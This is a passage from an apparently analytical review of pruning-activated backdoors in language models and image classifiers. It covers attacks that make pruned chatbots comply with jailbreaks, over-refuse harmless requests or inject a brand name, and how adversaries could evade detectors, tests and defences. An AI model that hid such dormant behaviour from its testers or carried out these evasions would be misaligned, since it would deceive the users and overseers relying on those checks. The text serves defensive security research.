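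*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes abrupt thresholds beyond which pruned models lose their safeguards, and attributes the losses under magnitude pruning to the removal of small weights that support refusals. The five base models in the attack study don't fit this account well. Magnitude pruning at 50% lowered the jailbreak rate in three of them and raised it by at most one point in the other two. However, pruning damaged two of the three with lower rates so badly that they may have been unable to write a harmful answer.

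Von Rad and colleagues conclude that a compressed model's performance is a poor guide to its safety. Their safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of harmful requests and the ability to recognise harmless ones. Because the score includes harmless requests, a model can't get a perfect score by refusing everything, which it could do on a test that used only harmful requests.

### Success on a model too weak to use

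After 2:4 Wanda pruning, the backdoored Llama3.1-8B complied with 63.7% of harmful requests, more than twice the base model's rate. The pruned model also scored 26.5% on MMLU, barely above chance, and solved 0.5% of the mathematics problems. Few people would deploy such a model, and its harmful answers might well be too garbled or mistaken to help anyone.

The scoring scale doesn't rule this out. An answer must contain explicitly prohibited content to score 4, but it need not carry out the user's request, so it can count as a successful jailbreak without being accurate or practical. The other two behaviours raise a similar problem. An adversary gains little by making a model refuse questions it can no longer answer properly, although an unwanted brand name would still be visible in a poor answer.

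The results at 20% sparsity are more worrying because the models still work. With Wanda at this setting, jailbreak rates in the five main models ranged from 87.3% to 96.3%, and average ability stayed within about 2 points of the unpruned backdoored models. But removing a fifth of the weights, scattered throughout the model, saves little computing power. Pruning to 2:4 sparsity speeds up the model on suitable chips but causes the most damage without retraining.

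At 50% sparsity, the results vary by model. After Wanda pruning, the honest Gemma-2-9B still had an average score of 62.3%, and the backdoored version complied with 91.0% of harmful requests. For models like this one, the attack usually succeeds and someone might plausibly use the pruned model. The Llama3.1-8B result is less convincing because the honest version kept only two-thirds of its average score.

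### The missing tests of magnitude pruning at 50%

Egashira and colleagues left out this setting because it damages honest models. That is a good reason for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, which both averaged below 25%, but it is less persuasive for Gemma-2-9B, which still averaged 56.6% and solved 45.0% of the mathematics problems.

The researchers also didn't apply this standard to 2:4 sparsity. After Wanda pruning at 2:4, the honest Llama3.1-8B averaged 22.1%, slightly less than the 22.5% it averaged under the excluded setting. Gemma-2-9B averaged 47.5%, about 9 points less than under that setting. One could defend the choice because 2:4 pruning speeds up computation despite the damage, whereas a user who wants 50% unstructured pruning can get a better model from Wanda.

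The omission probably doesn't make the attack look more effective than it is. At 20% sparsity, magnitude pruning removed more than 95% of the repaired weights in every model, and a higher cutoff should remove at least as many. It would also remove more of the injected weights, so the net effect on the attack is uncertain.

### Calibration on unfamiliar data

The main tests used general prose, from web pages and Wikipedia articles, as calibration data. A user might have good reason to choose other data, because Von Rad and colleagues found that calibrating on data suited to the task improved reasoning in pruned models by up to 50% in relative terms.

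Egashira and colleagues tried two such datasets, GSM8K (mathematics problems with worked solutions) and Open-Platypus (varied reasoning tasks), on the backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-7B. With Wanda, changing the dataset shifted each success rate by at most 7 points, and every rate stayed above 70%. The Wanda score depends on the calibration data only through the typical size of each input, and those sizes apparently don't differ enough between datasets to keep many repaired weights from being pruned.

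With SparseGPT, the attack's success depended heavily on the calibration data. At 50% sparsity, using Open-Platypus instead of Wikipedia lowered jailbreak success from 86.7% to 55.0%, over-refusal from 67.8% to 28.3% and content injection from 62.1% to 30.7%. Using GSM8K had little effect, and raised jailbreak success slightly to 90.0%. This may be because Open-Platypus resembles the test questions more closely than Wikipedia or GSM8K's mathematics problems do, so SparseGPT's adjustments better preserve the repaired model's normal behaviour on those questions.

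The researchers' description of the attack as still effective despite the mismatch is fair for Wanda, but over-refusal with SparseGPT fell as low as 11.9% at 20% sparsity. They give no results for base models pruned with the new data, so the backdoor's contribution $\Delta$ is uncertain in the jailbreak tests, where the base rate can be substantial.

### Quantizing the pruned model

A user who wants the smallest possible model may prune it and then quantize it. Egashira and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by applying 2:4 pruning and then quantizing with either FP8, an 8-bit format, or GPTQ, which stores weights in about 4 bits. The table gives attack success rates.

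| Behaviour and pruning | Pruned only | Pruned, then FP8 | Pruned, then GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, Wanda | 76.7% | 75.7% | 69.3% |
| Over-refusal, Wanda | 96.3% | 96.3% | 95.7% |
| Content injection, Wanda | 81.9% | 81.3% | 77.0% |
| Jailbreak, SparseGPT | 50.7% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Over-refusal, SparseGPT | 40.9% | 36.1% | 43.1% |
| Content injection, SparseGPT | 34.7% | 36.3% | 29.6% |

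Quantization didn't reliably weaken the attack. This makes sense, because pruning has already removed the weights that hid the malicious behaviour, and rounding the remaining weights does not restore the removed ones.

The largest change was a 14-point increase in jailbreaks after SparseGPT pruning and GPTQ quantization. Quantization may have strengthened the backdoor, or it may have damaged refusals as it might in any model. Pruning and quantizing a Qwen2.5-7B without the backdoor in the same way would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one. The test also covers only 2:4 sparsity, where the pruned models were already weak.

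### Automated judges

Using a language model as a judge makes it practical to score thousands of answers, but the judge makes mistakes. Suppose it correctly recognises a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful answers is $p$, the measured rate is

$$p_{\text{measured}} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

When two models have true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the measured difference is $(s-f)(p_1-p_2)$. With $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$, a true difference of 70 points would be measured as 63. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, its errors can shrink a difference but can't create one.

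That condition may fail when pruning has damaged the models. A judge might score clear answers accurately but make more mistakes on rambling or half-finished ones, which become more common after 2:4 pruning. Egashira and colleagues' judge evidently recognised plain refusals, since it gave the honest, unpruned Gemma-2-9B a jailbreak rate of 0.0%. They took their scoring instructions from earlier work and do not report comparing the judge's scores with human ones.

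Von Rad and colleagues did check their judges, which were different models, against human labels on 200 answers. GPT-4o agreed with people 97% of the time, and a smaller model trained to recognise harmful responses agreed 91% of the time. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.957 for GPT-4o but only 0.714 for the smaller model. The smaller model's kappa and its 91% observed agreement together imply a chance agreement of about 69%, so the raw percentage makes that judge look more reliable than it is.

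The over-refusal judge counts a refusal only if the model gives a reason, so a bare refusal lowers the measured rate. It also counts a request for more information as a refusal with a reason, even though asking may be sensible when a question is unclear. The language model used as the judge also wrote the refusals used for training, so it might detect refusals in its own style more readily, although a refusal is usually easy to identify whoever wrote it. Content injection avoids these problems because a text search can detect the injected word, so its weak results under SparseGPT are not a judging error.

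### One answer per question

Egashira and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Each question then has a single answer, which makes results easy to reproduce. But chatbots commonly choose at random among the likely tokens, so the same question can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next.

Greedy decoding could therefore make a backdoor look more dormant than it is. Suppose an unpruned model has a 5% chance of complying with a certain harmful request. Its greedy answer may well be a refusal, and the test would record no misbehaviour. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent random answers complies is

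$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n$$

which is about 64% for 20 answers. The base model might have the same hidden 5%, so a fair test would sample repeatedly from both. After pruning, the backdoored models' greedy rates were often above 90%, and random sampling would have to change many answers to overturn that result.

The researchers also capped answers at 512 tokens. A harmful answer that begins with a long preamble could reach the limit before it contains anything prohibited, and a brand name could appear after the cutoff. For both behaviours, the cap can only lower the measured success rate.

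### Tests by other researchers

Evans and Tanner, at Oxford, come closest to an independent check on language models. They trained a model and its pruned copies together, much as Tian and colleagues had done with image classifiers, and their backdoor needs an input trigger. Their results therefore support the general claim that pruning can activate a backdoor in a language model, but they did not test injection and repair.

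One evaluation used a task in which the model answers questions about a passage. The adversary wants a certain token in the question to make the model add another token to its answer. In RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than the five above, pruning 5% of the weights raised the attack's success rate from 1.0% to 99.7%, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 76.3%.

The result for Phi-2 (2.7 billion weights) is much weaker than it looks from the final success rate. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time at 20% sparsity, but it also succeeded 32.0% of the time before pruning. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.0% to 64.5%, whereas the same pruning lowered it only from 91.0% to 88.5% in the control model, which had an ordinary backdoor. Most of the drop must therefore have come from how the researchers trained the pruning-activated version, and a user who checked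 accuracy after pruning would easily notice it.

Egashira and colleagues have released their code, but no other group appears to have published a rerun of their injection-and-repair experiments. Their tables give one figure per combination and don't show how much it would vary if they retrained the model. The variation could be large. When Evans and Tanner repeated one of their own image-classifier experiments, the success rate at 10% sparsity averaged 41% with a standard deviation of 49 points, so the backdoor must have activated almost fully in some runs and hardly at all in others.

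## Detecting the backdoor and stopping it from activating

A tester can look for a pruning-activated backdoor in the model as released, or prune the model first and test the result. A hub would rather test the released model, because it could do so once for all users, but the adversary has prepared for this test. A user who can't rule out a backdoor may still be able to weaken it by changing how she prunes the model or by retraining it.

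### Two detectors for image classifiers

Tian and colleagues tried two detectors on their backdoored classifiers. One of them, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), uses a neural network to check other networks for backdoors. For each combination of image set and network design, the researchers trained 4,096 example models, half of them clean and half with ordinary backdoors that varied in trigger and target label. They then trained another network, the meta-classifier, to tell the two halves apart. The more a new model resembles the backdoored examples, the higher the score the meta-classifier gives it.

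Neural Cleanse, described in the section on 2:4 sparsity, needs no example models. It looks for a label that an unusually small patch can force on every image. Its usual cutoff can cause many false alarms, such as flagging six of ten clean MobileNet models trained on traffic signs.

To avoid depending on a cutoff, Tian and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC). If $b_1, \dots, b_m$ are the scores of the backdoored models and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ those of the clean ones,

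$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[b_i > c_j]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[b_i > c_j]$ is 1 if the backdoored model scores higher than the clean one and 0 otherwise, and a tie counts as one half. An AUC of 1 means that every backdoored model scored higher than every clean one, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. An AUC near 0 means that the scores separate the two groups well but in the wrong direction.

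Each test of the dormant backdoors compared five backdoored models with ten clean ones. That makes only 50 pairs, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

### Results before pruning

The table gives AUCs for unpruned models. The dormant backdoors are those that Tian and colleagues trained for 30% sparsity, with and without imitation of a clean model.

| Images and network | MNTD, ordinary backdoor | MNTD, dormant | MNTD, dormant with imitation | Neural Cleanse, ordinary backdoor | Neural Cleanse, dormant | Neural Cleanse, dormant with imitation |
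|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

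Both detectors found most ordinary backdoors. The exception was MNTD on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, where the researchers could not get the meta-classifier to train properly.

Dormant backdoors were much harder to detect, but detection was sometimes possible. MNTD still did fairly well on CIFAR-10 without imitation. According to the paper, Neural Cleanse reached an AUC of 0.8 in only one of 36 settings with dormant backdoors, including those activated by quantization. But the paper's table shows two settings that reached it, both for ResNet-18 on traffic signs without imitation. Detection was perfect in one of them, where the adversary had trained for a range of sparsities.

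Even then, Neural Cleanse seldom identified the right label. Its AUC on the adversary's actual target label never exceeded 0.40 for the pruning attacks, so it may have been reacting to some side effect of the training.

If a hub sets the cutoff so that MNTD wrongly flags 10% of clean models, MNTD catches about 72% of the ordinary backdoors, averaged over the six combinations. For dormant backdoors on CIFAR-10, it catches 66% without imitation and 38% with it. If one upload in a thousand had a dormant backdoor with imitation, the hub would flag about 260 clean models for each backdoored one it caught.

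Because the AUCs for traffic signs are near 0, a tester could reverse the scores and find almost every backdoored model, but the reversed detector would also flag any model that an honest developer had prepared for compression. Tian and colleagues trained clean models with the same simulated pruning but no trigger, and on traffic signs these also scored far lower than ordinary clean models.

The adversary in these experiments did not train against either detector. Imitating a clean model is a general precaution, and an adversary who knew which detector a hub used could presumably evade it more effectively.

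Neither method suits language models. MNTD would require thousands of example models, each with billions of weights. Neural Cleanse needs a list of labels to test. Li and colleagues, who developed the defence that isolates and removes critical neurons, note that methods built for a closed set of labels do not transfer easily to models that generate text.

### The same detectors after pruning

Tian and colleagues then pruned their CIFAR-10 models and ran the detectors again. All these models had imitated a clean model before pruning. The table gives the AUCs.

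| Network | Trained for 30%, pruned at 30%: MNTD | Neural Cleanse | Trained for 30–50%, pruned at 40%: MNTD | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| MobileNet | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

For ResNet-18 and MobileNet, the detectors now worked about as well as they did on ordinary backdoors. Neural Cleanse also identified the right target label.

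VGG-16 trained for a range of sparsities is an exception to the researchers' claim that testing the pruned model reliably reveals the backdoor. Neural Cleanse did worse than chance and MNTD only somewhat better, although the backdoor succeeded more than 89% of the time. The poor VGG-16 meta-classifier may explain the MNTD result but not the Neural Cleanse result, since Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.90 on ordinary backdoors in the same network.

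These figures probably make detection look easier than it is, because the attack was designed only to pass a test of the unpruned model. An adversary who expected a test of the pruned model could use a stealthier input trigger, or train the pruned copy to resemble a clean pruned model.

### A limit on inspecting weights

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, give a reason to doubt that any detector could find every backdoor from a model's weights. Their backdoor, in an image classifier, needs an input trigger and works from release, without pruning.

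The adversary alters only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. Let $w$ be the list of $d$ weights that feed one neuron. For some randomly chosen neurons in the layer, the adversary replaces this list with

$$\tilde{w} = w + \eta + \xi s$$

All the altered neurons in the layer share a secret direction $s$, a list of $d$ numbers of which only about $\sqrt{d}$ are not zero. The random number $\xi$ sets how strongly a neuron responds to that direction, and $\eta$ is random noise spread over all $d$ entries. The adversary designs the trigger to push the layer's inputs along $s$. Ordinary images hardly push the inputs in that direction, so the extra term has little effect on those images.

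A clean model with the same noise has weights $w + \eta$. Choudhary and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the original classifier, this noise hardly ever changes its answers, so a fair detector should pass the noisy model. To find the backdoor, a detector therefore has to notice the term $\xi s$. Subtracting $w$ and dividing by the noise's standard deviation $\tau$ leaves lists of random numbers that come from one of two distributions:

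$$\mathcal{N}(0, I) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathcal{N}(0,\, I + \theta\, s s^{\top}), \qquad \theta = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\xi$. In the clean model, the numbers vary equally in every direction. In the backdoored one, they vary a little more along $s$.

Telling these apart is called the sparse PCA detection problem. It would be easy if you knew $s$, but in a layer with 512 inputs, there are about $2 \times 10^{38}$ possible sets of positions for the 22 non-zero entries of $s$. Under a widely held conjecture, no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing when $\theta$ is small enough. Choudhary and colleagues prove that any efficient detector of their backdoor would also solve this problem. The proof covers detectors whose designers know exactly how the attack works, as long as they don't know the trigger, the target label or the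 adversary's random choices.

The researchers also tried three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, on ten pairs of models in each of nine settings. The absolute difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate averaged 0.12. Tossing a coin for each model would give an average of about 0.18.

If the conjecture holds, a hub can't rely on a clean scan of the weights to rule out a backdoor. Pruning-activated backdoors may be easier to find, because injection and repair don't use the carefully calibrated noise that the proof depends on, and they may leave traces that a detector could learn to recognise.

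The proof also applies only to layers that grow without limit, and gives no figure for a network of a particular size. The backdoor can reduce accuracy too. ResNet-18's accuracy on photographs of house numbers fell from 94.3% to 85.2%, which a user who knew the usual figure would notice. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether their attack would work on language models. They recommend more research on defences that disable a backdoor without having to find it.

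### Testing the model that will run

Tian and colleagues recommend testing a model in the form in which it will run. This works best against backdoors that need no input trigger. If a pruned chatbot complies with 90% of harmful requests, three such requests will almost certainly reveal the problem.

Weaker effects take more questions to detect. Once pruned with SparseGPT to 2:4 sparsity, the largest model that Egashira and colleagues attacked mentioned the adversary's brand in only 0.6% of its answers. A tester would need about 500 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention, and would then have to recognise it as odd.

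She also has to test for the right kind of behaviour. A list of harmful requests would not reveal content injection or over-refusal. An adversary could choose a narrower behaviour, such as bad advice on a single medicine, and a general test might not include any questions about it. Egashira and colleagues did not study an adversary who narrows the behaviour to pass tests of the pruned model.

The test must also use the same pruning settings as the user. Evans and Tanner found that backdoors in most of their image classifiers activated reliably at 10% sparsity, but those in MobileNetV2 needed 50%. They suggest that magnitude pruning first removes very small weights in this network's expansion layers, which leaves the main pathways for correct classification intact until sparsity is high. A tester who pruned MobileNetV2 lightly could approve a model that misbehaves when a user prunes it more.

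For language models, the settings include the pruning method, the calibration data and any later quantization. Compressing visual tokens adds more settings. Zhang and colleagues describe a compressor by how it scores tokens, how many it keeps, where in the model it discards the rest, whether the remaining tokens keep their original positions, and whether it merges discarded tokens into similar ones.

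A hub could test several compressed versions of each model. Dardini and colleagues note that researchers have proposed checks across several compression schemes, but argue that the model that runs can still differ from the one that was certified. A user can avoid this by saving the pruned file, testing it and deploying that same file. If she prunes the model again with different calibration data, she gets a slightly different model and needs to test it too.

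### Backdoors that also need an input trigger

If a backdoor also needs an input trigger, like the white square in the animal classifier, the model can pass ordinary tests even after pruning. Neural Cleanse can sometimes reconstruct the trigger if it is a small patch on an image.

An adversary has far more triggers to choose from when the trigger is text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model with an ordinary backdoor. The model answers factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user if the question begins with a particular short phrase. Without the phrase, its accuracy is about 88%, the same as before the adversary planted the backdoor. A tester who could only ask questions and read the answers would have to guess the phrase to find the backdoor.

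Researchers have combined pruning with an input trigger in language models, but only in fairly small ones. Evans and Tanner's pruned RoBERTa, described in the previous section, would have passed an accuracy test. Their backdoor in Phi-2 was less well hidden because the pruned model lost so much accuracy.

An adversary could presumably also add an input trigger to Egashira and colleagues' attack by including it in the training examples, which would make the pruned model much harder to test. Whether this would work in a large chatbot is an open question.

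### Calibrating on refusals

Users can also try to keep the backdoor from activating. Egashira and colleagues tested several ways to do this in the jailbreak scenario. They first tried changing the calibration data, which a user can do without altering the pruning software.

Security-aware calibration replaces the Wikipedia articles with 512 samples, each joining five harmful requests with refusals. The table gives jailbreak success rates and average benchmark scores at 50% sparsity, all as percentages.

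| Model and method | Attack success, Wikipedia | Attack success, refusals | Benchmark average, Wikipedia | Benchmark average, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 36.0 | 0.1 | 43.7 | 39.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Wanda | 92.3 | 93.3 | 38.6 | 37.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SparseGPT | 89.3 | 1.0 | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B, Wanda | 80.7 | 86.7 | 46.6 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 86.7 | 3.7 | 56.0 | 52.6 |
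| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda | 93.0 | 90.3 | 55.2 | 54.9 |

With SparseGPT, the attack almost stopped working. Its success rate on Llama3.1-8B fell from 36.0% to a reported 0.1%, though that last figure can't be exact, because one success in 300 requests would be 0.3%. With Wanda, the success rate hardly changed, and it rose in two of the three models.

The difference fits the earlier explanation for SparseGPT's weaker results. The repaired weights help the unpruned model refuse. Unlike Wanda, SparseGPT adjusts the weights it keeps, and if the calibration data consist of refusals, these adjustments tend to preserve that effect even though SparseGPT removes the repaired weights.

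Calibrating on refusals may make pruned models more likely to refuse in general, as well as preserving the repair. With SparseGPT, all three success rates fell below those of the honest models pruned with Wikipedia text, which were 14.3%, 5.0% and 17.3%. Calibrating on refusals also lowered the average benchmark score by 3.6 points with SparseGPT and 0.9 points with Wanda. The benchmarks would not necessarily show whether the models had started to refuse harmless requests.

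The test favoured the defence because the calibration samples came from the same collection of questions and refusals that the adversary had used for repair, and covered about half of it. A real user would not have the adversary's training data, and their own refusals might preserve the repair less well. However, the harmful requests in the final test came from a different collection, so the effect carried over to new questions.

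The user also has to choose SparseGPT and know that the hidden behaviour is a jailbreak. Calibrating on refusals seems unlikely to help against content injection. Ordinary questions and answers might help more, since calibrating on Open-Platypus halved the success of content injection with SparseGPT. Egashira and colleagues did not test an adversary who expected this defence. They conclude that choosing calibration data with security in mind does not reliably prevent the attack by itself.

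### Putting removed weights back

The lowest-scoring weights hold the repair that masks the malicious behaviour, so a user might try restoring those weights after pruning. Egashira and colleagues restored 5% of the weights to models pruned at 50%, which left them at 45% sparsity.

They first restored exactly the weights the adversary had repaired, which they identified from the base model's scores. They then restored the 5% of weights with the lowest scores after the attack, which a user with only the released model could also do. The table gives the jailbreak success rates.

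| Model and method | No weights restored | Repaired weights restored | Lowest-scoring weights restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 36.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B, Wanda | 92.3% | 1.3% | 35.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B, SparseGPT | 89.3% | 2.7% | 54.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Wanda | 80.7% | 5.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 86.7% | 3.7% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda | 93.0% | 14.0% | 75.3% |

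Restoring the repaired weights stopped nearly all the misbehaviour. When the user had to guess which weights those were, the success rate of harmful requests fell by 34 points on average, but more than a third still succeeded in five of the six cases.

The guess misses some of the most important weights because repair raises the scores of the weights it changes, and those it changes most are the most likely to leave the bottom 5%. The user then restores other weights that do less to hide the behaviour.

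Egashira and colleagues think it unrealistic that someone with only the released model would know the original scores. But if the adversary altered a well-known model, a user may be able to download the original from its developer and score its weights herself. She would still have to know which share of the weights the adversary repaired. An adversary who expected her to restore the lowest-scoring 5% could use the next 5% for the repair instead. Pruning at 20% sparsity should still remove most of those weights, though the smaller safety margin might make the attack less reliable. The researchers did not test such an adversary.

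A user with a trustworthy copy of the original could also run a simpler check. Injection and repair leave the weights in the middle of the ranking unchanged, and the user might notice this by comparing the two files with the weights sorted by score. This pattern would not be conclusive, since gentle fine-tuning can also leave many weights unchanged when a file stores them at low precision. An adversary could easily obscure the pattern by altering the middle weights slightly.

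### Fine-tuning the pruned model

A user may want to fine-tune a pruned model anyway to recover some of the ability it lost. The software that Egashira and colleagues used can do this while keeping the removed weights at zero. They fine-tuned the jailbreak version of Qwen2.5-7B after pruning it to 2:4 sparsity.

Fine-tuning on general instructions improved the model's benchmark scores but did not stop the attack. When half the examples were harmful requests paired with refusals, the benchmark scores improved about as much, and the attack success rate fell to near zero after five training steps, or about 160 examples at 32 per step.

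General instructions contain few harmful requests, so training on them provides little signal for changing how the model answers those requests. The same data might work better against over-refusal and content injection, because it would train the model to answer helpfully without mentioning the adversary's brand. However, the researchers tested it only against the jailbreak.

The refusals again came from the collection the adversary had used. Egashira and colleagues say that fine-tuning works only if the user can identify how someone has compromised the model and can collect suitable data. This is fairly easy for jailbreaks, because a user could add refusals to her fine-tuning data as a routine precaution. It would be much harder for her to prepare for a behaviour she hasn't thought of.

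The adversary in this test did nothing to make the backdoor resist fine-tuning. But an adversary can plan for a user's fine-tuning, since Gloaguen and colleagues have built backdoors that fine-tuning activates.

Backdoors with an input trigger can survive fine-tuning because clean examples don't contain the trigger. Fine-tuning barely affected Guo and colleagues' 2:4 backdoors. Results can vary widely even for one attack. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the fully connected layers of their backdoored classifiers for 20 passes through a set of clean images equal in number to 1% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor still succeeded more than 99% of the time in two of three networks. In ResNet-18 trained on house numbers, its success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1%.

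Accuracy on ordinary images often recovered much sooner, so a user who judged the repair by accuracy alone could wrongly think it had worked. On CIFAR-10, one network's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after a single pass, close to the clean model's 80.2%, while the backdoor remained fully effective.

### Logit-Margin Repulsion

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) describes a defence for image classifiers that the user applies before pruning. The user needs the model's weights and a set of correctly labelled clean images about 1% the size of the training set, but doesn't need to know the trigger or whether the model has a backdoor.

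A classifier gives each label a score, called a logit, and answers with the highest-scoring label. A backdoor raises the target label's logit above the correct label's. Logit-Margin Repulsion trains the model to keep the target label's logit far below the correct label's on clean images, so that the same increase no longer changes the answer.

The defence first finds the target label. It trains a copy of the model to give wrong answers on clean images until its accuracy is near that of random guessing. This suppresses the parts of the network that recognise ordinary objects but leaves the backdoor largely intact. The suspected target is the label to which the damaged copy gives the highest average log-probability. Yang and colleagues report that this identified the right label in every case they tried.

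Call the suspected label $c$, the correct label $y$ and the logit of label $j$ $z_j$. For every clean image whose correct label isn't $c$, the defence adds the penalty

$$L_{\text{DSC}} = \max\left(0,\; z_c - \max_{j \neq c} z_j + m_1\right)$$

with $m_1 = 3$. The penalty disappears once some other label leads the suspect by at least 3 points. If "cat" has a logit of 6 and the suspected label "dog" has 4, the penalty is 1. Suppose a white square adds 2.5 points to "dog" after pruning. With the original lead of 2, the answer changes to "dog". With a lead of 3, it stays "cat".

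Two other terms protect ordinary accuracy. One is the usual cross-entropy, which the defence switches off for images of the suspected label so as not to strengthen the backdoor. The other applies when the correct label does not lead its closest rival by at least half a point:

$$L_{\text{CM}} = \max\left(0,\; \max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y + m_2\right), \qquad m_2 = 0.5$$

The total loss is $L_{\text{SCE}} + \alpha L_{\text{DSC}} + \beta L_{\text{CM}}$, where $L_{\text{SCE}}$ is the selective cross-entropy, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

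The defence then compares the last layer's weights for the suspected label from before and after this training. It removes the inputs to that layer whose weights changed most, since the backdoor may depend on them. Finally, it briefly fine-tunes the model on all the clean images, which restores accuracy on the suspected label.

An experiment on an ordinary backdoor supports the idea that the margin matters. With deliberately gentle training, cross-entropy alone left the attack success rate at 92.7%. Adding the penalty on the suspected label lowered it to 69.6% with a margin of 1, 36.0% with a margin of 5 and 4.8% with a margin of 10.

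Yang and colleagues tested the defence against a pruning-activated backdoor, using Tian and colleagues' attack on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 images. The backdoor was trained to activate at any sparsity from 30% to 90%. Without the defence, pruning at 50% sparsity raised the attack success rate from 0.40% to 99.99%. When they applied the defence before pruning, the success rate was 1.54%.

Accuracy fell from 90.9% before pruning to 81.7% after it, or to 84.1% with the defence. Even with no defence in place, a user who saw the nine-point drop might have rejected this model.

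Some older defences also worked well in the same test. MNP, which removes neurons according to the size of their weights, lowered the attack's success rate to 4.71%. IAP lowered it to 6.84% and RNP to 7.56%. These results contradict the paper's overview, which lists MNP and RNP as unable to counter pruning-activated backdoors. Fine-pruning did much worse, leaving the success rate at 83.0%.

The evidence comes from one network, one image set and one sparsity. The main experiments also do not test the defence against an adversary who knows about it. Such an adversary might spread the backdoor over several target labels, because the defence looks for only one, or simulate the defence during training, as Tian and colleagues do with pruning.

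Logit-Margin Repulsion would need a different version for language models. It can push one suspected label away from all the others because a classifier gives each image a single label and the user knows the correct one. When a chatbot complies with a harmful request, no single word corresponds to the target label, and many different answers would count as correct refusals.

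## Whether the attack's assumptions hold in practice

A pruning-activated backdoor can only do harm if people obtain the model and prune it. The argument that these backdoors are a practical danger has four premises:

1. People use models from publishers they have no particular reason to trust.
2. They prune those models themselves.
3. They use predictable pruning methods and do little retraining afterwards.
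4. Anyone who checks the model's safety does so before pruning, not after.

All four assumptions have to hold for the same user. To use made-up numbers, suppose 100,000 people download a model and a tenth of them prune it. Half of those use a method the adversary prepared for and don't retrain, and 80% of these skip safety tests afterwards. The backdoor then activates unnoticed for 4,000 users. If only one person in a thousand prunes the model and the other shares stay the same, it activates unnoticed for 40, so the number of users affected depends heavily on the share who prune. Even 40 users could matter if one of them built a popular application with the pruned model.

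### Models from unknown publishers

People routinely share altered versions of well-known models on Hugging Face. Egashira and colleagues point to the site's wide adoption and to vLLM's more than 50,000 stars on GitHub, where users can star projects they like. Both facts show that many people run downloaded models, but not how often they choose a stranger's copy over the original developer's.

A user who downloads Qwen2.5-7B from the company that trained it is exposed only if that company is the attacker. Any other attacker has to give people a reason to prefer an altered copy, such as better performance in a particular language.

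### Pruning support in vLLM

Egashira and colleagues wrote in 2025 that vLLM provides magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT by default. A companion library called LLM Compressor does the pruning and vLLM runs the pruned model, but the description otherwise fits the documentation of the time. A vLLM page from July 2025 listed SparseGPT, magnitude pruning and sparse fine-tuning, for both unstructured and 2:4 sparsity. The reference page for LLM Compressor 0.7.1, vLLM's *llmcompressor.modifiers.pruning*, also documents Wanda.

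Most of this support has since gone. In December 2024, Red Hat (2024), a software company that contributes to vLLM, announced new code for running 2:4 models on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, with twice the theoretical multiplication speed. But the April 2026 release notes for vLLM 0.19.0 list its 2:4 code among the removals. According to the LLM Compressor 0.10 documentation (vLLM, *What is LLM Compressor?*), the library no longer supports sparse compression, including 2:4, "due to lack of hardware support and user interest".

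The hardware explanation is puzzling because LLM Compressor's *int4 Weight Quantization of a 2:4 Sparse Model* lists three generations of NVIDIA chips that could run such models. The lack of interest is more relevant to whether people prune. This is the maintainers' judgement, and they give no numbers, but they had little reason to drop a feature that many people used.

SparseGPT stayed in the documentation a little longer. It was still in the table of algorithms for LLM Compressor 0.10, but it is not in the table for 0.13. A newer reference page, also titled *llmcompressor.modifiers.pruning*, lists only two methods, REAP and MoNe, and neither removes individual weights. The library therefore seems to have dropped all three methods that Egashira and colleagues attacked. However, Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Supported model compression workflows* still listed SparseGPT in August 2026, perhaps because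 it describes an older version.

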